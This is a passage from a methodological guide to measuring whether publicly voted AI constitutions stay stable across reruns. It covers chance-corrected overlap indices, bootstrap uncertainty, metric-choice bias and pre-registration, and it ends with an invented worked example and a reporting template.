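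Treating a rewording as the same principle adds a ninth shared statement and raises the expected number to 2.25. Treating the reversal as the same adds a tenth. With five shared principles as the ceiling, the results are these:

| Pairs counted as shared | Observed | Expected by chance | Corrected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical wording only | 2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Also the accessibility principles | 3 | 2.25 | 0.27 |
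| Also the principles on medical advice | 4 | 2.50 | 0.60 |

The worst matching rule gives the highest score after correction for chance. The correction removes the extra similarity that a lenient rule gives to random sets, but it does not show whether two particular principles were wrongly matched.

If reruns with menu A had shared only four of five principles on average, the ceiling would be 4. The corrected overlap with the rewording included would then be 0.75/1.75, or 0.43, instead of 0.27, because part of the apparent effect of the menu would have been ordinary variation between reruns.

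The corrected overlap of 0 reflects the differences between the menus and a high floor, since each run selected half its menu. It does not mean that people voted at random. If they had, a tau of 0.93 on the eight shared statements would be very unlikely. Small sets are also a weak test, because random selection would give at least two identical principles 72% of the time and, with the accessibility statements merged, at least three shared principles 38% of the time.

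The same share of overlap is more informative when the menu of statements is longer. If two runs each selected 75 principles at random from the same 275 statements, they would share about 20 on average and almost never as many as 38. Sharing 38, or about half, would therefore be good evidence of stability, even though the corrected overlap would be only about 0.32.

### Corrections from feature selection

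Machine-learning researchers have studied this problem in *feature selection*, where software decides which measurements to use for a prediction, such as which genes to use to identify a disease. If slightly different data lead the software to choose different genes, researchers have less reason to believe that those genes matter. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed an index for two sets of k items selected from the same n:

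index = (r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n)

Here r is the number of shared items and k²/n is the number expected by chance. In her example, two runs each rank ten features, and their top-three lists share two features. An overlap of 0.9 would be expected by chance, so the index is 1.1/2.1, or 0.52. She required an index to rise with the overlap, to have fixed limits and reach its maximum when the sets are identical, and to give random sets a constant value whatever their size.

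The index assumes that both runs chose from the same list, so it applies directly to the eight statements that were on both menus. Each run selected three of those eight, and two of the selections were shared. Chance would give an overlap of 3 × 3/8 = 1.125, so the index is (2 − 1.125)/(3 − 1.125) = 0.47, compared with 0 for the full sets.

Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, extended Kuncheva's list of conditions to five and found that none of the 15 published measures they checked met all five. The examples in this table apply these conditions to ways of comparing constitutions.

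| Condition | Example that fails it |
|---|---|
| The measure works for sets of any size | Kuncheva's index, which needs sets of equal size |
| It rises whenever the selection of items varies less | A score that records only whether the sets are identical |
| Its limits do not depend on the size of the menu or sets | Hamming distance as a count of principles |
| It reaches its maximum if, and only if, all the sets are identical | The overlap coefficient, which is 1 for three principles taken from a list of 75 |
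| Random selection gives the same average whatever the size | The shared fraction, which averages k/n |

The last condition rules out the Jaccard index as well. Random selection gives a higher index on average when each set includes more of the menu, so a convener who selected more principles could seem to have a more stable process. In the running example, random selection gives an average Jaccard index of 0.27, slightly above the observed 0.25.

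Nogueira and colleagues proposed a measure that meets all five conditions and handles any number of runs. For each statement on a menu of d, the evaluator finds p, the share of the M runs that selected it, and calculates a variance of p(1 − p) × M/(M − 1). This is 0 for a statement that every run selected or every run rejected. If the runs select k̄ statements on average, then

stability = 1 − (average variance) / [(k̄/d) × (1 − k̄/d)]

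The denominator is the average variance expected from random selection. Of the eight shared statements in the running example, only those on law and uncertainty have a variance above 0, and each has 0.5. The average variance is 1/8, the denominator is 3/8 × 5/8, and stability is 0.47 again. Nogueira and colleagues prove that their measure equals Kuncheva's index when all the sets are the same size, and that it equals Fleiss' kappa if each run counts as a judge who marks every statement as selected or rejected. They borrow a scale on which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent, but those limits are conventions and were not designed for constitutions.

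When similar items count as shared, the floor has to include the matches between them that would occur by chance. In *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020) recalculate the expected overlap under the same matching rule. If an evaluator had counted the accessibility principles as shared but kept the floor at 2, the corrected overlap would have been 0.33 instead of 0.27. When a menu has many near-duplicates, no general formula gives the floor, so Bommert and Rahnenführer estimate it by drawing random sets of the same sizes, scoring each pair under the rule and averaging the scores.

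A score for sets of different sizes also needs a suitable maximum. Bommert and Rahnenführer use the square root of the product of the two sizes instead of the size of the smaller set. If one set is a list of 75 principles and the other is three principles taken from it, the maximum is √(3 × 75), or 15. If both sets came from the same menu of 275, they would share 0.8 principles on average by chance, and the corrected score would be (3 − 0.8)/(15 − 0.8), or about 0.15.

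### Accidental matches

Matching has a floor of its own, because a judge sometimes accepts two principles that have different meanings. Suppose this happens for 2% of unrelated pairs and the mistakes are independent. A principle with n candidates in the other set then finds at least one false partner with probability

1 − 0.98ⁿ

The chance of a false partner is 10% with five candidates, but 78% with 75. Two constitutions of 75 principles could therefore have nothing in common and still appear to cover 78% of each other. Even if each principle were allowed only one partner, about two-thirds of the principles could still be paired. To keep the chance of a false partner below 5% with 75 candidates, the judge could wrongly accept no more than about one pair in 1,500.

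Rescaling gives a better estimate of the real coverage. If the observed coverage is 90% and the floor is 78%, the rescaled score is (0.90 − 0.78)/(1 − 0.78), or about 0.55, so about 55% of the principles have real counterparts. This assumes that the judge recognizes every true match. If it misses some, the ceiling is below 1.

The risk may still exceed 10% if the judge receives only the five closest candidates, because it is most likely to misjudge those. Its error rate on them may be much higher than 2%.

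An evaluator can estimate the judge's error rate by including pairs of principles known to be unrelated, but a small test leaves that rate quite uncertain. If the judge wrongly accepts ten of 500 unrelated pairs, the true rate could be from about 1% to 3.6%. With 75 candidates, the floor for coverage would then be between about 50% and 94%. Running the whole matching procedure on several pairs of unrelated constitutions is safer because it measures the floor directly and doesn't assume the mistakes are independent.

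### How uncertain the score is

Different participants would have produced a somewhat different score. The *bootstrap* estimates the size of this difference without a new vote. For a process with 1,002 participants, the evaluator draws 1,002 people at random from the voting record, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator then recalculates the endorsement rates and selects the principles again. The evaluator should draw people rather than individual votes because one person's votes are related.

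Comparing two such samples from the same run gives an estimated ceiling. Comparing one sample with the original result would understate the noise, because only one of the two sets would vary. The estimate will still tend to be too high for a full rerun, because the bootstrap keeps the same menu of statements, whereas in a rerun new participants would write new statements and moderators would make new decisions.

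To put an interval around the rescaled score, the evaluator draws new samples from both runs, recalculates the score, floor and ceiling, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Recalculating only the score would make the interval too narrow, because the floor and ceiling are also estimates.

Averages over several runs need a different method. Six runs give 15 pairs, but each run belongs to five of them, so the pairs are not independent. Suppose five runs produce the same constitution and the sixth shares nothing with them. Ten pairs score 1 and five score 0, averaging 0.67. Treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.13.

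A better method is to leave out each run in turn and recalculate the average. Leaving out the unusual run gives 1, and leaving out any other gives 0.60. The standard *jackknife* formula, which estimates uncertainty from these changes, gives a standard error of 0.33, more than twice the first figure. The error is larger because the low scores all come from one run, and six runs are too few to show how often such a run occurs.

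Nogueira and colleagues also base their confidence intervals on the number of runs. In simulations with 100 runs, their 95% intervals contained the true stability about 94% of the time. Running software 100 times is practical, but a convener who has to recruit 1,000 people for each run may manage only a few.

With so few runs, an evaluator can test whether the menu has an effect by shuffling the labels. Suppose the convener runs each of two menus three times, with participants assigned at random. The evaluator compares the average similarity of runs with the same menu to that of runs with different menus, then repeats the calculation for every other way of dividing the six runs into two groups of three. There are only ten divisions, including the actual one, so even the clearest result has a 10% chance of occurring if the menu makes no difference. With four runs of each menu, there are 35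 divisions and that chance falls to about 3%.

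## Choosing metrics so that they neither hide nor exaggerate instability

The two constitutions in the running example differ in three ways. The accessibility principle is reworded, the principle on medical advice is reversed, and the principles on the law and on uncertainty swapped places after a near tie. A measure of whether the constitution changed should ignore the rewording and respond more strongly to the reversal than to the swap. None of the scores from the earlier sections does all of this.

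| Measure | Score | Rewording | Reversal | Near-tie swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.98 | Left out | Left out | Lowers the score |
| Kendall's tau | 0.93 | Left out | Left out | Lowers the score |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.50 | Lowers it most | Lowers it | Lowers it |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 0.76 | Lowers it most | Barely lowers it | Barely lowers it |
| Jaccard index, exact wording | 0.25 | Lowers it | Lowers it equally | Lowers it equally |
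| Jaccard index, rewording matched | 0.43 | No effect | Lowers it | Lowers it equally |
| Jaccard index, reversal matched too | 0.67 | No effect | No effect | Lowers it |
| Mean best match of embeddings | 0.83 | Lowers it a little | Lowers it even less | Lowers it most |
| Agreement on refusals | 90% | No effect | Lowers it | No effect |
| Cohen's kappa on refusals | 0.46 | No effect | Lowers it | No effect |

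Rank-biased overlap with p at 0.5 gives more weight to the change in accessibility than to the more important change in medical advice. The score would have been 0.20 higher if the accessibility principles had kept the same wording, but only 0.03 higher if the medical principle had stayed the same. This is because accessibility comes second in the ranking and medical advice comes fourth.

The Jaccard index of 0.43 is the best single description of the change in the text, but it counts a contradiction and a near tie as equally large changes. Only the contradiction affects the refusal scores.

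### Choices that bias the result

An evaluator can make the same two runs look more or less alike without any error in arithmetic.

| Choice | Direction | Effect in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out statements found on one menu | Hides change | Tau of 0.93 covers three of the five principles in each set |
| Average the embeddings | Hides change | Cosine of 0.92 despite the reversal |
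| Match principles by topic | Hides change | Jaccard index rises from 0.43 to 0.67 |
| Add prompts that both models refuse | Hides change | Kappa rises from 0.46 to 0.80 |
| Require exact wording | Exaggerates change | Jaccard index falls from 0.43 to 0.25 |
| Put a hard cutoff between near ties | Exaggerates change | Exact Jaccard index is 0.25 with five principles and 0.50 with six |
| Divide the two sets into principles differently | Exaggerates change | Jaccard index falls from 0.43 to 0.13 |
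| Use mostly prompts that provoke disagreement | Exaggerates change | Agreement falls from 90% to 10% |

The figure of 0.13 is for a case where an editor combined menu A's principles on truth and privacy into one sentence, leaving set A with four principles. If the judge accepted only whole principles that make the same demand, the combined sentence would match nothing in set B, and the accessibility principle would be the only match among eight distinct principles.

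In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) studied LIME, a tool that explains a model's decision about a text by listing the words that most influenced it. They replaced a few words in the text with near-synonyms, such as "vomit" with "puked", and looked for cases where the list changed a lot. For one pair of lists, the similarity scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, depending on the measure. The lowest score came from a measure they call Kendall's tau, but their formula counts the positions where the two lists have different words, so the standard coefficient might have given a different result.

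Burger and colleagues called LIME unstable on a text if they could push the similarity of its word lists below a threshold. With a 50% threshold and the Jaccard index, they succeeded on 98% of the medical texts. When they gave partial credit for synonyms, the rate fell to 8%. With rank-biased overlap at p = 0.5, the rate was 24% with or without this credit. Most of the instability under the Jaccard index therefore came from treating synonyms as unrelated words.

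Their remedy would need a change before anyone used it on constitutions, because they measured synonymy with word embeddings, which can also place opposites close together. They mention a scale on which an antonym scores −1, but they used one that runs from 0 to 1.

A measure called *sign agreement* does not count opposites as matches. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023), two models' explanations share a feature only if it is among the most influential in both and pushes the decision in the same direction. For constitutions, the features would be topics and the signs would be the positions taken on them. The sets in the running example share four of five topics, but only three have the same sign, so the gap of 0.20 is the share of principles that reversed.

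Broad categories can also make different lists seem equivalent. Researchers had found very little overlap between lists of genes for predicting the course of breast cancer, and supporters replied that the lists captured the same biological processes. In *Do Two Machine-Learning Based Prognostic Signatures for Breast Cancer Capture the Same Biological Processes?*, Drier and Domany (2011) tested this claim for two important lists, correcting for the large number of processes compared. They found significant agreement on only one process, cell proliferation. Similarly, two constitutions could agree on "safety" and little else.

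Cutoffs cause a related problem in research on AI abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews the argument that abilities seem to appear suddenly because tests give credit only for exactly correct answers, while the model's probabilities improve smoothly. It concludes that this explains only some of the jumps, since others also appear in continuous measures. When a principle drops out of a constitution, an evaluator can likewise check how much its endorsement rate changed. A cutoff can also hide change, since a very popular principle can lose a lot of support and still be selected.

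*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) argues that researchers worry too much about the choice of measure. It used three similarity measures to compare 27 representations, the numerical patterns that encode a set of inputs. The three measures produced similar rankings, but changing which inputs were included changed the main result by more than the result's own size. The running example partly supports this. Leaving out statements found on only one menu doubles the exact Jaccard index from 0.25 to 0.50, while using the shared fraction instead gives only 0.40. But measures of constitutions often differ in what they include, as tau and the Jaccard index do, so choosing a measure often also determines what is included.

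### Using disagreement between metrics

When two metrics disagree, the pattern suggests where to look for the cause.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| High rank correlation, low overlap of selected sets | Near ties at the cutoff, or statements found on one menu | Recalculate the overlap with shared statements only, then compare the remaining gaps in votes with their standard errors |
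| Similar texts, different behavior | A reversal | Read the closest pairs and ask whether following one principle means following the other |
| Different texts, similar behavior | Redundant wording, or models that ignore their principles | Test each unshared principle on both models and on a model trained on neither set |

In the running example, the first pattern has both causes. The unshared statements account for part of the low overlap, and the near tie between the law and uncertainty principles accounts for the rest. If the two principles had been 30 points apart in each run, the evaluator would have found a real change in support that barely affected tau.

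If two constitutions have similar texts and no contradictory pairs of principles, but the models trained on them behave differently, the difference may come from training. To check, the evaluator can train another model on one of the constitutions with a different random seed. If the two models trained on the same constitution differ as much as the original pair did, the constitutions need not be the cause.

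In a well-studied case from cancer research, different gene lists lead to similar predictions. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled data on 1,372 breast cancer samples and repeatedly drew smaller groups from them. Lists of the 100 most predictive genes, each from a group of 100 samples, shared an average of 1.33% of their genes. Yet predictors built from groups of that size gave the same answer for 83.3% of patients on whether the cancer would return within five years. Kim used different rules to choose the genes in the two tests, so the figures do not describe exactly the same lists. Kim's explanation is that many genes are active together, so different ones can carry the same information.

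The predictors agreed with one another much more often than they were right. With 500 training samples, they agreed on 96.5% of patients, but even the best method made the wrong prediction for 34.7% of patients on average. Similar predictions were therefore not evidence that the lists were right.

The third check is needed because two models can behave alike either because their constitutions encourage the same behavior or because training on the constitutions had little effect. Suppose only one constitution explicitly asks for the model to admit when it is unsure, and both models do so on 70% of suitable prompts. If a model trained on neither constitution does so on 30%, the other constitution probably encourages the same behavior in different words. If that model also reaches 70%, neither constitution has had a visible effect on the behavior.

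Agreement between two models may not extend to a larger group. *Low Concordance between Gene Expression Signatures* compared eight gene lists for one type of breast cancer and found that median agreement fell from 79.4% for two lists to 48.5% for all eight. Some of this fall is expected, because a larger group is more likely to include a list that differs from the rest. A convener who tests several menus should publish the agreement for each pair as well as for the whole group.

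### Matching the metric to the decision

*A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* (Heyard, Pawel and colleagues, 2025) found 50 metrics for judging whether a repeated study agrees with the original. It concluded that each suits a different question and none is best in general, so researchers should decide on the question before the metric. For a public process, the question depends on what the convener will do with the result.

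| Decision | Primary metric | Result in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a ranking of statements | Tau-b, with the share of statements it covers | 0.93, covering 8 of 12 statements |
| Adopt a list of principles | Jaccard index with rewordings matched and reversals unmatched | 0.43 |
| Train a model | Agreement between the models on each topic | 0 of 10 medical prompts, 90 of 90 others |
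| Claim that the public chose these principles | Share of principles selected under both menus, compared with reruns of one menu | 3 of 5, with no reruns for comparison |

Changes below the cutoff matter to someone who publishes a full ranking as the result, but not to someone who adopts a list. If a convener will publish only the top of the ranking, rank-biased overlap is more suitable than tau, with p set to match the number of statements readers will see.

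Anyone training a model should look at each topic separately and also compare the texts of the principles, in case the models have not learned them.

The claim that the public chose the principles needs the strongest evidence. In the running example, the convener could make that claim about truth, privacy and accessibility, which won under both menus. They could say that more than three-quarters of voters supported the law principle both times, but not that its place in the constitution did not depend on the menu. For medical advice, they could not say that the public chose to permit it or to prohibit it, because no voter saw both statements. Holding a new vote that offered both statements would be more useful than adding a metric.

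### One metric or several

Choosing a single metric in advance makes it harder to report only a favorable result. *Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results* (2020) counts at least 16 measures of stability for feature selection and warns that researchers may be tempted to choose the one that makes their method look most stable. If an unstable process has a 20% chance of passing each of five independent tests, its chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Tests of the same two constitutions are usually related, which lowers that chance, but being able to choose among them still gives an evaluator an advantage.

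The choice of metric greatly affected the success rate in a project that repeated published research. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tested claims from 164 papers and applied 13 measures of success. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from pooling the original and new data, which favors success because every original result was positive. The lowest came from asking whether the original effect fell within the new study's confidence interval, so an effect much larger than the original also counted as a failure. The rates also varied because some measures did not suit every paper.

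A single metric can hide the difference between an effect that disappears and one that reverses. Tyner and colleagues found that 49.3% of papers replicated by the most common measure, a statistically significant result in the original direction. Another 9.7% had a significant result in the opposite direction, and 40.4% showed no significant effect. A success rate alone would have combined these last two groups. Comparisons of constitutions should also count reversed principles separately from those that disappear, because the two affect users differently.

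Taking a majority vote among the metrics does not solve the problem. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (2021) assessed 97 positive findings by five criteria. Thirteen passed all five, 21 failed all five, and the other 63 passed some and failed others. The paper offered a majority rule as a summary, and 40% of the findings passed it. But in the running example, several measures change little or not at all in response to the reversal, so a majority vote could hide it even when other measures detect it. Adding more measures of topic would make this more likely.

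Clinical trials offer a workable compromise. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomized trials, recommends that researchers specify a primary outcome in advance, usually only one, along with secondary outcomes. It also recommends explaining whether these belong to a *core outcome set*, an agreed minimum that every trial in a field should report. An evaluator of constitutions could choose one primary metric to suit the decision and a small fixed set of others to catch what it misses. Whatever the scores, the evaluator should list every reversal in words. If several groups reported the same core set, readers could compare their results.

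### Fixing the details before the vote

Naming a metric in advance leaves many choices open. In the running example, an evaluator who promised only to report "the Jaccard index" could publish any of four figures. The index is 0.25 with five principles and exact wording, 0.50 with six principles and exact wording, and 0.71 with six principles if the rewording counts as a match. If the reversal also counts as a match, the two sets of six count as identical and the index is 1.

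*Outcome pre-specification requires sufficient detail to guard against outcome switching* (Kahan and Jairath, 2018) demonstrates the same problem with a trial of two blood transfusion policies, whose main clinical outcome was further bleeding. Kahan and Jairath varied three parts of the outcome's definition: whether it included bleeding that had never stopped, how doctors confirmed the bleeding, and whether it covered bleeding until day 28 or only in hospital. The eight combinations gave odds ratios from 0.23 to 0.94, where 1 means no difference between the policies, and five were statistically significant. Kahan and Jairath suggest publishing the computer code for the outcome in advance. This was one trial, and they chose the alternative definitions afterwards to show what could happen.

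Clinical researchers sometimes change their planned outcomes. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* found differences between the registered and published primary outcomes in 104 of 212 trials. In 21 of those, the researchers kept the outcome but changed the time frame or metric. Only 16 of the 104 reports justified the change. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* cites a review of 27 studies in which the median rate of such discrepancies was 31%.

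For a comparison of constitutions, the plan should therefore specify these details:

- the score used for selection, the number of principles and the treatment of ties
- the rule for splitting principles into single ideas
- who judges matches, what question they answer and how they settle disagreements
- the embedding model, if any, since Yi and colleagues warn that different embeddings make scores on the same metric hard to compare
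- the test prompts and the categories for responses
- the threshold for calling the result stable

The threshold for counting results as a match can determine whether they look stable. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 34% of independent reanalyses matched the original result within 0.05 on a standard scale of effect size. With a tolerance four times as wide, 57% matched. In 74% of the reanalyses, the analysts reached the same conclusion as the original, and in 2% they reached the opposite one.

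An evaluator can make a threshold meaningful by stating it as a number of principles. A convener who would accept one replacement in a list of five needs four matches, which is a Jaccard index of 0.67. Under a separate rule, any reversal would rule out a finding of stability, so four good matches could not outweigh one contradiction. The evaluator should also allow for an inconclusive result. Heyard and colleagues describe a *correspondence test* in which two results can be equivalent, different, trivially different or impossible to classify with the available data. For constitutions, a simple version is to call the result inconclusive if the uncertainty interval around the score includes the threshold.

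The evaluator should register the plan publicly before the first vote. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) explains that this works only if researchers report every planned analysis and every departure from the plan. Registration does not prevent ordinary mistakes. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* acknowledges defects that its own pre-registration, error log and software tests did not catch. If an evaluator discovers after the vote that the matching rule is wrong, it is best to correct it and publish the scores under both rules.

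### A reporting template

This template assumes the convener in the running example wanted to adopt a list of five principles. The plan, its threshold and the votes are all invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Adopt five principles for training a model |
| Material compared | Top five by endorsement rate from two menus of ten statements, eight of them shared |
| Primary metric | Jaccard index, one-to-one matching, rewordings matched and reversals unmatched |
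| Threshold, set before the first vote | At least 0.67 (four matches) and no reversals |
| Primary result | 0.43 (three matches), below the threshold |
| Reversals | "Do not give medical advice" (menu A, 82%) and "Give medical advice" (menu B, 81%); neither menu offered both |
| Rewordings accepted | "Be easy to use for people with disabilities" and "Be accessible to disabled users" |
| Principles without a partner | "Do not help break the law" (menu A) and "Admit when unsure" (menu B), two points apart in each run |
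| Rankings | Tau 0.93, covering 8 of 12 statements and three of five principles in each set |
| Overlap with exact wording | Jaccard index 0.25 |
| Behavior | Same decision to answer or refuse on 0 of 10 medical prompts and 90 of 90 others |
| Floor and ceiling | Random selection would give 2.25 matches on average; no rerun with the same menu |
| Departures from the plan | None |
| Finding | The list did not meet the standard for stability; hold a vote that offers both medical principles before adopting either |
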